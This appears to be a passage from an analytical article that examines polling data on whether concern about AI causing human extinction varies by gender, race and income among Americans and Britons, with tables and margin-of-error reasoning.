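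Some people are still undecided about this risk. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, 45% of all respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race and 18% were not sure. Only 8% of respondents were unsure what effect AI would have on society.

### General AI questions

On general questions about AI, women are more negative than men. In March 2024, 51% of women and 38% of men expected AI's effects on society to be negative, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The gap has lasted, at 11 points in March 2025 and 10 points in the spring of 2026. Chance could easily account for the slight narrowing from 13 points. Between 2025 and 2026, the share expecting negative effects rose by 5 points among men and 4 points among women.

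Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports the same pattern in a February 2026 survey about the next 20 years. According to The Washington Stand, the news site of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, 33% of women and 27% of men in Pew's survey expected AI to affect them personally for the worse, and nearly half of women expected a negative effect on society. A 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries also found that women were more likely than men to be more concerned than excited about AI.

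| Fieldwork | Source | Answer | Men | Women | Women minus men | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | YouGov | Negative effect on society | 38% | 51% | +13 | ±7.6 |
| March 2025 | YouGov | Negative effect on society | 35% | 46% | +11 | ±7.7 |
| August 2025 | YouGov | Negative feelings about AI | 35% | 43% | +8 | ±7.5 |
| February 2026 | Pew, in The Washington Stand | Negative effect on them personally | 27% | 33% | +6 | About ±3 |
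| February 2026 | Pew, in The Washington Stand | AI is moving too fast | 58% | 68% | +10 | About ±3 |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov | Negative effect on society | 40% | 50% | +10 | ±7.5 |

The margins for Pew assume a sample like that of its 2025 survey of American adults. Every gap in the table exceeds its margin, though the August 2025 gap only just does. The gaps all run in the same direction and come from two pollsters with different kinds of sample, so chance is a poor explanation for them.

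The gender gap comes at least as much from men's optimism as from women's pessimism. In the August 2025 survey, 34% of men and 16% of women felt positive about AI, a difference more than twice as large as the gap in negative feelings. In spring 2026, 39% of men and 23% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on society.

Similar shares of men and women answered "very negative" in both of those surveys. It was the answer of 19% of men and 20% of women in August, and of 22% of men and 25% of women the following spring. Most of the extra negative answers from women were milder. The earlier surveys are less consistent with this pattern. In March 2025, 20% of women and 14% of men chose "very negative".

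The gap also does not extend to every question about AI. In the spring 2026 survey, 76% of both men and women wanted AI to be more regulated. Women were 3 percentage points more likely than men to want much more regulation, and men were 3 points more likely to want somewhat more.

### Does the gap really shrink on extinction?

The March 2025 survey provides the best evidence because the same people answered questions about AI's effect on society and about extinction. Women were 11 points more likely than men to expect a negative effect on society and 1 point more likely to be concerned about extinction.

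The answer options could explain some of this, because respondents could say that AI's effect on society would be neither positive nor negative, while the extinction question had no neutral answer. But YouGov also gave people a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to tick all that applied. 52% of women ticked "concerned", compared with 41% of men, yet women were no more likely, or barely more, to be concerned about AI ending the human race.

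The "not sure" answers don't explain the contrast either. When they are excluded, the gender gap on the question about society in March 2025 is about 12 points (52% of women and 40% of men), compared with 4 points on extinction.

The two gaps are not necessarily different from each other, even though only one exceeds its margin of error. The difference between them is 10 points, and if the two questions had gone to separate samples, its margin would have been √(7.7² + 7.6²), or nearly 11. The true margin is probably smaller, because people who are negative about AI's effect on society are presumably more likely than others to worry about extinction, and part of the sampling error would then cancel out. The published tables don't show how strongly the two answers are related, so we can't calculate how much smaller the margin is.

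The other surveys give a somewhat better test. The gender gap on questions about society averaged 11.5 points across March 2024 and spring 2026, with a margin of error of about 5.3 points. The gender gap on extinction was 1 point in March 2025, with a margin of 7.6. The difference between the two gaps is 10.5 points, with a margin of 9.3. This is a little larger than chance would usually produce, but it compares answers from different years.

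The gender gap is therefore probably smaller on extinction than on general AI questions. Unlike the age gap, it shows no sign of fully reversing, since men were not more worried than women on either kind of question. Using the general questions as a substitute would suggest that women are about ten points more worried than men about extinction, which probably overstates the difference.

Gender gaps in surveys of this size still warrant some caution because they can appear and disappear. In March 2025, 41% of women and 31% of men said they did not trust AI at all to make ethical decisions, a 10-point gap that exceeded its margin of error of 7.6 points. A year later, the figures in YouGov's survey were 35% and 36%. The gaps in reported feelings also changed. The gap on "concerned" fell from 11 points to 4. Men and women had been equally likely to say they were "scared", at 22%, but women were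 now 8 points more likely to say so.

The near-tie on extinction could shift in the same way. The August list question and the very large 2023 survey make it less likely that the March 2025 result was a fluke, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

### Outside the United States

British women are also more negative than British men about AI. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the United Kingdom, conducted from 16 to 22 April 2026. Among women, 44% disagreed that AI is positive for humanity and 18% agreed, while 41% disagreed that AI will improve their lives and 22% agreed.

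Men were more evenly divided. King's College London's announcement of the findings, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, reports that 24% of the whole sample agreed that AI is positive for humanity and 39% disagreed. If men and women each made up half the sample, about 30% of men agreed and 34% disagreed. The gap between women and men in disagreement is then about 10 points, similar to the American gap on society and well above a margin of error of about 4 points before weighting. Men were slightly more likely to agree than disagree that AI is positive for the United Kingdom (33% to 29%), while women were more likely to disagree (34% to 23%).

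This survey question is about AI in general, although the phrase "positive for humanity" may sound close to asking about survival. The American results are a reason not to assume that a question about extinction would have shown the same ten-point gap.

Results by gender on extinction questions are much harder to find outside the United States. When a survey asked British respondents to name, without a list, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, about 9% mentioned AI. Men were substantially more likely than women to mention nuclear weapons, but these results don't show whether men and women differed on AI. On general questions about AI, the gender gap is at least as clear in Britain as in the United States.

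## Are white people more worried than Black, Hispanic and Asian people?

White Americans don't seem to worry more than Black or Hispanic Americans that AI could cause human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16% of white, 17% of Black and 20% of Hispanic respondents chose robots or AI. The differences are small enough to be chance and, if anything, are the opposite of what the privilege claim predicts. But this evidence comes from one question in one survey, so it is weaker than the evidence on women and men. YouGov published no figure for Asian Americans.

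The results differ for general questions about AI. White respondents are at least as negative as Black and Hispanic respondents on most of them, and far more negative on some. A reader who saw only these questions could easily conclude that mainly white people fear AI.

### Black, Hispanic and white answers about extinction

The weights in the August 2025 survey had a standard deviation of 0.851, which makes every margin of error about 1.31 times as wide as in a simple random sample. The margins below use that factor and the share of each group that chose AI.

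| Group | Respondents | Chose robots or AI | Margin | Difference from white respondents | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 721 | 16% | ±3.5 | – | 7% |
| Black | 145 | 17% | ±8.0 | +1 (±8.8) | 21% |
| Hispanic | 178 | 20% | ±7.7 | +4 (±8.5) | 11% |
| Other | 84 | Withheld | – | – | Withheld |

These groups are small enough that sizeable differences could have gone undetected. Black people could be anywhere from about 8 points less likely than white people to choose AI, which would be half the white rate, to about 10 points more likely. Hispanic people could be anywhere from about 4 points less likely than white people to 12 points more likely.

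Pooling the Black and Hispanic respondents makes the comparison with white respondents more precise but hides any difference between the two groups. About 19% of the pooled group chose AI, about 3 points more than among white respondents, with a margin of error of about 7 points on that difference. So if white people are more likely than Black and Hispanic people taken together to choose AI, the gap is probably no more than about 4 points.

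The survey was large enough to detect some racial differences on other causes. Among Black respondents, 39% chose a pandemic, compared with 25% of white respondents, a gap of 14 points with a margin of error of 11. An asteroid was chosen by 22% of white and 11% of Black respondents, a gap of 11 points with a margin of error of 8, and a religious apocalypse by 13% of white and 4% of Hispanic respondents. Comparing two groups with white respondents on 11 named causes would produce about one gap larger than its margin of error by chance, and the survey found several. It would probably also have detected a racial gap on AI as wide as the one on pandemics.

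Black respondents were three times as likely as white respondents to answer "don't know", a 14-point gap that is well outside its margin of 9. Among those who gave an answer, about 22% of both Black and Hispanic respondents chose AI, compared with 17% of white respondents. These gaps of 4 and 5 points are within their margins, and as with women and men, there is no strong reason to think that undecided people would have split like the others. Black respondents also chose "don't know" more often elsewhere in the survey, so their high figure on this question probably has little to do with extinction in particular. For example, 25% could not say whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 16% of white respondents.

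A bigger problem is that the question is about likelihood, so it can't show whether the groups are equally concerned. The limit of three choices could also distort the comparison, because a group that is very worried about pandemics has fewer choices left for AI.

Most American adults are white, so most worried Americans would be white even if white people were no more likely than others to worry. That alone doesn't meaningfully support the majority reading of the privilege claim, since the same would be true of people who worry about earthquakes.

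### General AI questions

The widest racial gap comes from a March 2024 YouGov survey, in which 52% of white respondents, 33% of Hispanic respondents and 20% of Black respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society. Only 102 Black and 142 Hispanic people answered, so the figures for those two groups each have a margin of error of about 10 points. The gaps are still too large to be due to chance.

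Black and Hispanic respondents were both less negative about AI than white respondents, but in different ways. Black respondents were more likely to expect positive effects (42%, compared with 27% of white respondents). Hispanic respondents were about as likely as white respondents to expect positive effects (28%), but more likely to expect effects that were neither positive nor negative (31%, compared with 13%). Combining Black and Hispanic respondents into one "non-white" group would have hidden this difference.

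The August 2025 survey shows the same pattern. In it, 37% of Black respondents felt positive about AI, compared with 25% of Hispanic and 23% of white respondents. Combining the Black and Hispanic groups would give about 30% and suggest that minorities in general feel more positive about AI than white people do, but nearly all of the difference comes from Black respondents.

A poll of 1,067 likely voters found much smaller differences. In *Artificial Intelligence: 72% of Voters Are Concerned*, the polling company Rasmussen Reports and the free-market think tank the Heartland Institute (2025) report that 73% of white, 70% of Black and 63% of Hispanic voters were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Black voters were more likely than white voters to be *very* concerned (38% versus 30%), though that gap could be due to chance.

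The best check is a larger survey that Kennedy and colleagues ran for Pew, with 5,023 respondents. It found that 52% of white, 51% of Black and 47% of Hispanic adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. They don't publish the number of respondents in each racial group. If the sample matched the American adult population, which is about 12% Black and 17% Hispanic, it included about 600 Black and 850 Hispanic respondents, and the margin of error for the difference between either group and white adults is about 5 points.

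| Fieldwork | Source | Answer | White | Black | Hispanic | Black minus white | Hispanic minus white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | YouGov | Negative effect on society | 52% | 20% | 33% | −32 (±11) | −19 (±11) |
| April–May 2025 | Rasmussen | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 73% | 70% | 63% | −3 (about ±11) | −10 (about ±11) |
| June 2025 | Pew | More concerned than excited | 52% | 51% | 47% | −1 (about ±5) | −5 (about ±5) |
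| August 2025 | YouGov | Negative feelings about AI | 42% | 25% | 34% | −17 (±10) | −8 (±10) |
| August 2025 | YouGov | Drawbacks outweigh benefits | 37% | 28% | 36% | −9 (±11) | −1 (±10) |

(The Rasmussen margins assume weights about as uneven as YouGov's.)

White respondents are at least as negative as the other groups in all ten comparisons in the table. Only three of the gaps are clearly larger than expected by chance, all of them in YouGov data, and the gap between white and Hispanic respondents in Pew's survey is borderline.

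Pew's survey found a gap of 1 point between Black and white people, so it does not confirm the gap of 17 or 32 points in YouGov's data. The difference between the two pollsters is too large to put down to chance. It may come partly from the samples, since Black people who join YouGov's opt-in panel may be more comfortable with technology than Black Americans in general.

But the sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Pew's respondents also differed by race on other questions. Pew found that 47% of white adults and 26% of Black adults had little or no concern that reluctance to use AI will make people miss out on a better life. In the same survey, 17% of white adults and 27% of Black adults thought AI had been made a bigger deal than it really is.

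The wording probably also matters. The gap between Black and white respondents is widest when the question is whether AI is good or bad, and it almost disappears when the question is about concern, as in the Pew and Rasmussen polls. Someone can expect AI to benefit society and still be concerned about it. If many Black respondents think this way, they would probably be about as concerned as white respondents on an extinction question too. However, two polls of each kind are weak evidence for a general pattern.

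White respondents were more positive than Hispanic respondents on some general questions about AI. In August 2025, 46% of white respondents said that AI had already had a positive effect on healthcare and medicine, compared with 38% of Black and 34% of Hispanic respondents. The gap between white and Hispanic respondents exceeds its margin of 10 points. Hispanic respondents were also less likely than white respondents to say that AI's benefits for society outweigh its drawbacks (17% versus 26%, with a margin of 8 points), but were no more likely to say that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

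### The same respondents on AI and on extinction

The August 2025 survey allows the most useful comparison because the same people answered both kinds of question. Black respondents were 17 percentage points less likely than white respondents to feel negative about AI, but 1 point more likely to name it as a probable cause of extinction. These gaps differ by 18 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points if we treat the questions as if they had gone to separate samples. The gap between Black and white respondents therefore probably does differ between the two questions.

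However, far fewer people chose AI from the list than felt negative about it, which leaves less room for a gap in percentage points. Black respondents were about 0.6 times as likely as white respondents to feel negative about AI. If the same ratio applied to the extinction question, about 10% of Black respondents would have chosen AI, compared with 16% of white respondents. That 6-point gap is within the comparison's margin of error of nearly 9 points. The survey therefore can't rule out that Black people are less worried about extinction by the same proportion as they are less negative about AI, though it makes this less likely than the general question alone would suggest.

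Hispanic respondents went from 8 points below white respondents to 4 points above. Both gaps are within their margins of error, and the 12-point change could also be due to chance.

### Asian Americans and the column called "Other"

In August 2025, YouGov published asterisks instead of answers for the 84 respondents in its "Other" column, who presumably included its Asian American respondents, along with Native Americans and people of more than one race. It did the same for 70 people in March 2024 but published the answers of 102 Black respondents, so its cut-off seems to be about 100 people.

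Withholding the column is reasonable. With 84 respondents, an answer that 16% of people give would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and the column would mix groups that have little in common. Readers also can't work out the hidden figure from the total. If these respondents are 8% of the weighted sample, rounding the total to the nearest whole percentage point could shift their implied figure by about 6 points in either direction, and rounding in the other columns could add more error.

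Pollsters report race differently, but none of these polls gives a usable result for Asian Americans. AIPI has one "Asian / Other" column of 65 people. Rasmussen and Heartland publish an "Other" column of 64 people, 75% of whom were concerned about AI, but the margin of error is at least 11 points before weighting. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), with 1,519 respondents, has columns only for white, Black, Hispanic and other respondents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults about AI in June and July 2026 and split the results by party, age and use of AI, but not by race.

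An ordinary poll includes too few Black and Asian American respondents to estimate either group's views precisely. The Annenberg poll, for example, reports a design effect of 1.67. If 12% of its respondents were Black, there were about 158 of them, with a margin of error of 10 points. If 6% were Asian American, there were about 79, with a margin of 14 points. A poll with the same design effect would need about 640 Asian American respondents to bring their margin down to 5 points, and therefore nearly 11,000 respondents in all.

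A cheaper solution is to oversample, which means interviewing more people from a small group than its share of the population, then weighting their answers down to match that share. Pew did this in June 2025 by inviting every non-Hispanic Asian member of its panel, so Kennedy and colleagues can report separately on Asian adults, although only those who speak English. On the question about concern and excitement, the three percentages printed for Asian adults add up to 112, so at least one must be wrong. The figures for several other questions do add up, and they show that Asian adults are unusually familiar with AI and relaxed about it.

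| Answer in Pew's June 2025 survey | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 45% | 49% | 47% | 65% |
| Interact with AI at least several times a day | 31% | 27% | 29% | 39% |
| AI has been made a bigger deal than it is | 17% | 27% | 27% | 39% |
| Would not let AI help with daily tasks at all | 28% | 29% | 24% | 13% |
| Have little or no control over AI in their lives | 63% | 45% | 47% | 40% |
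| Not concerned about missing out through reluctance | 47% | 26% | 27% | 30% |

"Minority" is a useful category for some rows but not others. On control and missed opportunities, Black, Hispanic and Asian adults resemble each other and differ from white adults. On willingness to let AI help, Black and white adults are almost identical, and Asian adults are the exception. On frequent use, the Asian figure is higher than the white one and the Black figure is slightly lower, so a merged column would tend to show no difference. Asian and white adults differ by 15 points or more on five of the six rows (17 on the last), and even a few hundred Asian respondents would be enough to establish gaps that large.

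Asian Americans are more likely than others to think AI is overhyped, but this is only weak evidence that they worry less about extinction. People who are more familiar with AI are not reliably less worried about where it leads. Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to have heard a lot about AI and to use it often, yet they were the most worried about extinction in 2023.

### Who is missing, and how old the groups are

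Surveys of this kind also miss part of each minority group. Kennedy and colleagues interviewed people in English and Spanish, let them answer by telephone if they preferred, and weighted Hispanic and Asian respondents by whether they were born in the United States. YouGov's August 2025 survey was online and included only adult citizens, and its published method doesn't mention Spanish interviews or weights for language or birthplace. Such a survey can include the right number of Hispanic respondents but too few immigrants among them.

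We can't tell from the results how much leaving people out of the surveys changes the figures, but the effect could easily be larger than the 4-point gap on extinction. Suppose a quarter of Hispanic adults could not have been in YouGov's survey because they are not citizens or would not take a survey in English. If they were half as likely as the Hispanic respondents to choose AI, the figure for all Hispanic adults would be 17.5%, close to the white figure. If they were twice as likely, it would be 25%. The same problem affects Asian Americans, many of whom are immigrants, and Pew's restriction to English speakers leaves out the people most likely to be missing from other surveys.

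Racial gaps can also partly reflect age. Hispanic adults, and to a lesser extent Black adults, are younger on average than white adults, and pollsters keep that difference so that each group in the sample resembles the real one. In August 2025, 21% of adults under 30 chose AI from YouGov's list, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. If a group's share of under-30s were 10 points higher than among white adults, and its share of people aged 65 and over 10 points lower, the age difference would raise its figure by about 1 point. That could explain some of the 4-point gap between Hispanic and white adults, but probably not all of it. On YouGov's April 2023 question about concern, where the young were twice as worried as the old, the same age difference would add about 3 points.

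On general questions about AI, by contrast, younger people have tended to be less negative than older people. In March 2024, 29% of adults under 30 and 56% of those aged 65 and over expected AI to affect society negatively, so the same difference in age would lower the younger group's figure by nearly 3 points. This explains only a small part of the 19-point gap between white and Hispanic respondents, and even less of the 32-point gap between white and Black respondents.

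That downward effect may since have weakened. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 47% in June 2025 to 55% in June 2026, compared with 59% of people aged 65 and over and 52% of adults overall. Pew's analysis doesn't break these results down by race, but if young Black and Hispanic adults have followed the same trend, the already small racial gaps in its 2025 survey may have closed or reversed.

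The share of women also differs by race. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 62% of Black respondents were women after weighting, compared with 51% of white respondents. Women are usually about ten points more negative than men on general AI questions, so this would make Black respondents' results about 1 point more negative than if both groups had the same share of women. It should make almost no difference on extinction, where women and men gave nearly the same answers.

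## Does worry about extinction from AI rise with income?

Richer Americans may be somewhat more likely than poorer ones to see AI as a likely cause of human extinction, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, 21% of those with family incomes of $100,000 or more chose robots or AI, compared with 15% of those below $50,000. The privilege claim also covers gender and race, but on this question only the income difference is in the direction the claim predicts.

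Polls differ on whether attitudes to AI in general vary with income. A 2025 Quinnipiac University poll found that poorer people were far more negative about AI than richer people, whereas YouGov has mostly found little difference, or that richer people were slightly more negative.

### Extinction by family income

| Family income | Respondents | Chose robots or AI | Margin | Difference from lowest band | Don't know |
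|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 450 | 15% | ±4.3 | – | 14% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 292 | 16% | ±5.5 | +1 (±7.0) | 8% |
| $100,000 or more | 242 | 21% | ±6.7 | +6 (±8.0) | 6% |

Given these margins, people in the top band could be anywhere from 2 points less likely to 14 points more likely than people in the bottom band to choose AI. Nearly all of the increase comes between the middle band and the top one. Pooling the two lower bands gives a figure of about 15%, but the difference between that and the top band has a margin of error of 7.6 points, so it could still easily be chance.

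Poorer respondents were 8 points more likely to answer "don't know", a difference larger than its margin of error of about 6 points. Among people who gave an answer, 17% in each of the two lower bands and 22% in the top band chose AI, so "don't know" answers account for only about 1 point of the 6-point gap in choosing AI. Richer people also didn't choose more causes overall, as those who answered chose between 2.3 and 2.4 on average in every band.

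If the gap is real, people with family incomes of $100,000 or more are about 1.4 times as likely to choose AI as people in the bottom income band. That would support a weak version of the claim that worry rises with income, but it would give little support to the claim that high earners make up most of the people who worry. If the bands' weighted sizes are close to their numbers of respondents, the top band supplied about 31% of the people who chose AI and stated an income, and the bottom band about 41%. The top band also includes women and people of every race.

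The list question measures likelihood, not concern, and has no scale of intensity, so it can't show whether being "very concerned" follows the same income pattern as being concerned at all.

People who have worked in the technology industry offer a rough check on whether concern rises with income, because people with high incomes are more likely to work in it. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 11% of people with family incomes of $100,000 or more currently worked in the industry, compared with 3% of those under $50,000. Among people who had ever worked in the industry, 43% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. They were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), because fewer of them were unsure. Leaving out the unsure, 46% of technology workers and 48% of all adults were concerned. The survey included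 roughly 350 such workers, giving a margin of error of about 7 points, so these figures rule out only a large difference. The comparison is also limited because many people who have worked in technology do not have high incomes.

### Concern, excitement and expected harm

Poll questions about AI in general do let people say how strongly they feel. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone and reported the results for four bands of household income.

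| Answer in March 2026 | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000–200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 40% | 39% | 39% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 79% | 84% | 83% | 76% |
| Very or somewhat excited | 29% | 35% | 36% | 52% |
| More harm than good in daily life | 60% | 55% | 55% | 41% |
| More harm than good in health care | 54% | 45% | 45% | 29% |
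| More harm than good in education | 62% | 63% | 71% | 62% |

The tables don't give the number of respondents in each income band. If 30% of the sample were in the lowest band and 10% in the highest, the margin of error for a difference between the two would be at most about 12 points. The 9-point gap in strong concern would fall within that margin, but the gaps in excitement and in expected harm to daily life would exceed it.

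Concern is fairly flat across income bands and doesn't rise steadily with income. The richest households differ mainly in how excited they are about AI. Many seem to be concerned about it and still expect to gain from it. The gap between rich and poor also varies by subject. On health care, the richest group was far less pessimistic than the poorest, but on education the two were equally pessimistic.

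Strong concern fell more clearly with income in the 2025 poll of likely voters by Rasmussen and Heartland. The share who were very concerned about AI was 35% among the 407 people under $50,000, 33% among the 404 between $50,000 and $100,000, and 24% among the 208 between $100,000 and $200,000. The 11-point difference between the first and third bands is just above its margin of error of about 10 points. The share who were concerned at all changed little, at 71%, 76% and 70%. Above $200,000, 15% were very concerned and 61% were concerned at all, but that band had only 31 people, so the 15% is about five respondents. "Not sure" answers ranged from 2% to 8% across the four bands and explain little of these differences.

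In March 2024, YouGov also found that people with the highest incomes were the least likely to expect AI to have a "very negative" effect on society. The share was 13% among people with family incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 19% in the lowest band and 22% in the middle one. By its August 2025 survey, the difference had disappeared, and 19% or 20% of every band felt very negative about AI. Strong worry about AI in general may be a little rarer among people with higher incomes, but the evidence is mixed and doesn't show that the same is true of worry about extinction.

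### Why Quinnipiac and YouGov disagree

In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 59% of people with household incomes under $50,000 said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 30% of those with household incomes above $200,000. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that lower-income Americans tend to see AI as a threat, while higher-income Americans tend to see it as a benefit.

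A year earlier, YouGov had found almost the opposite. In its poll, 40% of the 490 respondents with incomes under $50,000 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 50% of the 324 in the middle band and 47% of the 234 in the top band. The poorest group was 29 points more negative than the richest in Quinnipiac's poll but 7 points less negative in YouGov's.

The income bands explain some of the difference between the YouGov and Quinnipiac polls. YouGov's top band starts at $100,000, so it combines very rich households with many that are only comfortable. If Quinnipiac's $100,000–200,000 band was twice as large as the one above it, then about 35% of everyone over $100,000 expected more harm than good. That would shrink the gap in Quinnipiac's poll from 29 points to 24 and leave the two polls 31 points apart.

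Neutral answers explain about as much again. YouGov let people say that AI's effect would be neither positive nor negative, and 24% of the lowest band did so, compared with 13% of the top band. Another 10% and 7% were not sure. Poorer respondents were therefore less likely than richer ones to give a negative answer, but they were also less likely to give a positive one (25% against 33%). Quinnipiac offered no neutral answer, so the polls are easier to compare if we count only people who took a side:

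| Negative share of those who took a side | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | Over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2024: effect on society | 62% | 59% | 59% |
| YouGov, March 2024: effect on own life | 57% | 49% | 49% |
| Quinnipiac, April 2025: day-to-day life | 69% | 56% | About 40% |
| YouGov, August 2025: feelings about AI | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| YouGov, August 2025: drawbacks against benefits | 57% | 53% | 56% |
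| Quinnipiac, March 2026: day-to-day life | 70% | 59% | About 55% |

On this measure, YouGov's results for society are almost flat across income bands instead of pointing the other way, and the polls are about 26 points apart. Quinnipiac also asked about people's own lives. On that subject, YouGov's lowest income band was 8 points more negative than its top band. That gap could be chance, but if it is real, about 21 of the original 36 points remain unexplained.

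The rest of the difference between the polls may come from how the pollsters find respondents. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, while YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which may miss some of the pessimism among poorer people if those who join are unusually comfortable with technology. This is a guess, because the two pollsters also asked different questions. The year between the polls is a weaker explanation, because YouGov's results were still flat across income groups in August 2025, four months after Quinnipiac's interviews.

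The income gap in Quinnipiac's results narrowed between April 2025 and March 2026. The share of people who expect AI to do them more harm than good hardly changed in the lowest income band (59% to 60%), but it rose from 37% to 55% in households earning $100,000 to $200,000 and from 30% to 41% in those earning more. Jaiswal's description therefore now fits the highest income band better than the one below it.

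YouGov's survey of February and March 2026 also found more optimism about AI in the top income band, but little difference in pessimism between the middle and lowest bands. Among people with family incomes of $100,000 or more, 37% thought that AI's effects on society had been positive, compared with 28% of the middle band and 29% of the lowest. The share who thought the effects had been negative was 44% in the lowest band, 41% in the middle band and no more than about 44% in the top one.

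### How well income measures privilege

These polls record the income of a household or family, not of the person answering, so a student who lives with wealthy parents may count as affluent. The income bands also don't adjust for how many people share the income. Economists often assume that a household of four needs about twice as much as a person living alone, because people who live together share rent and heating. On that assumption, a family of four with $110,000 lives about as well as a single person with $55,000, but YouGov places them in different bands. The bands don't adjust for local prices either, and a given salary buys much more in rural Mississippi than in San Francisco.

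Income is also a poor guide to wealth. A retired couple with a paid-off house and large savings may report less than $50,000 a year, while a young lawyer with heavy student debt may report $150,000.

Many people also decline to give their income. In the August 2025 survey, the three bands add up to 984 of the 1,128 respondents, so 13% gave no income. That share was 8% in March 2024 and 11% in early 2026. This is enough to affect the result on extinction. If the bands' weighted sizes match their numbers of respondents, the topline of 16% implies that about 11% of the people who gave no income chose AI, though rounding alone could move this by several points. In the extreme case where all of them were affluent, the figure for the top band would fall from 21% to about 17%, almost closing the gap with the lowest band. Rich people do have an obvious reason not to disclose their income.

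YouGov doesn't weight its samples by income, so the people in each income band may not be typical of Americans with that income. Verasight does weight by income, but it published its result on AI dominating humans only for the whole sample.

The largest problem for testing the privilege claim is that the polls' top income bands are too broad to single out the very rich. A quarter of the people who told YouGov their income were in the top band, which could include a nurse married to a teacher as well as the founder of an AI company. Quinnipiac's top band starts at $200,000, still far below the fortunes of the technology executives Crawford had in mind.

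### Education as a second measure

Using education instead of income avoids some of these problems. Education describes the individual respondent, doesn't depend on household size, and seems to be something people are more willing to report. In early 2026, every respondent in YouGov's tables had an entry for education. But a degree indicates class more than money, and the education figures below are all about AI in general.

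Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that people with less education were more likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. This doesn't necessarily mean that they worry more, because the question combines two feelings, and American results suggest that the difference comes from excitement. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% of graduates said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 77% of other adults. Graduates were also more likely to be excited about it, by 43% to 31%.

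As with income, strong concern doesn't follow the same pattern as overall concern. Almost the same shares of graduates and non-graduates were very concerned (39% and 38%), so the gap in overall concern came mainly from people who were "somewhat" concerned. The pattern was similar in the poll by Rasmussen and Heartland. Overall concern was 65% among voters whose education ended with a high school diploma and 76% among those with a college degree, a gap just above the poll's margin of error, but the shares who were very concerned were 33% and 31%, respectively.

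Non-graduates were nevertheless more likely than graduates to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, by 48% to 36% in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll and by 58% to 51% in March 2026. In YouGov's early-2026 survey, graduates were slightly more likely than non-graduates to think that AI's effects on society had been negative (46% against 42%), but also to think they had been positive (32% against 28%). Among people who gave either answer, 59% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates thought the effects had been negative.

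## Are affluent white men, taken as one group, unusually worried?

Affluent white men are at most about a third of the Americans who are concerned about AI ending the human race. It is harder to say whether they are more concerned than everybody else. The gaps in concern about extinction by gender, race and income described so far are all small enough to be chance, but none of the crosstabs behind them has a column for affluent white men.

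A few studies that estimate the effects of several traits together give little sign that affluent white men are unusually worried. However, most of them measure attitudes to AI in general, and their results are for each trait separately, not for gender, race and income combined.

### What separate columns can hide

Suppose a pollster interviews 800 people, 100 in each of eight groups, and gets these invented results:

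| Worried about extinction (invented) | White men | White women | Other men | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Less affluent | 30% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Of the 400 men, 40% are worried, and so are 40% of the 400 women. The share is also 40% among white people, people of other races, affluent people and less affluent people. Separate crosstabs by gender, race and income would therefore show no differences, even though 50% of affluent white men are worried, compared with 39% of everybody else. Splitting the sample by two traits at once wouldn't reveal this either, because 40% of white men, 40% of affluent men and 40% of affluent white people are worried.

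Real opinions rarely cancel out so exactly. The example works only because it assumes, for no obvious reason, that affluent women of other races are just as worried as affluent white men. A more realistic problem is that affluent white men are a small part of all men, all white people and all affluent people, so even a large difference in this group barely changes the figures in the three columns.

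Even a large difference between affluent white men and everybody else would look much smaller in separate results for gender, race and income. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, people chose likely causes of extinction from a list. About a quarter of those who stated their income were in the top band. If men and white people were as common in that band as in the whole sample, affluent white men were about 8% of respondents. Suppose they were 20 points more likely than everybody else to choose AI, and that the other respondents did not differ by gender, race or income. Men would then be about 3 points more likely than women to choose AI, white people about 2 points more likely than others, and the top income band about 6 points more likely than the rest.

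YouGov found that men were 1 point less likely than women to choose AI, white people were about 3 points less likely than Black and Hispanic people, and people in the top income band were 6 points more likely than those in the lower two. The gender and race results are slight evidence against a 20-point difference for affluent white men, but each is within the margin of error of the result that such a difference would produce. The income result matches it, although many other patterns would also produce a 6-point gap. Separate results for gender, race and income therefore can't rule out even a very large difference for affluent white men.

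### The largest share of the worried they could be

The topline test of the majority reading also gives a ceiling on the group's share of the worried:

largest possible share of the worried = affluent white men as a share of adults / worried people as a share of adults

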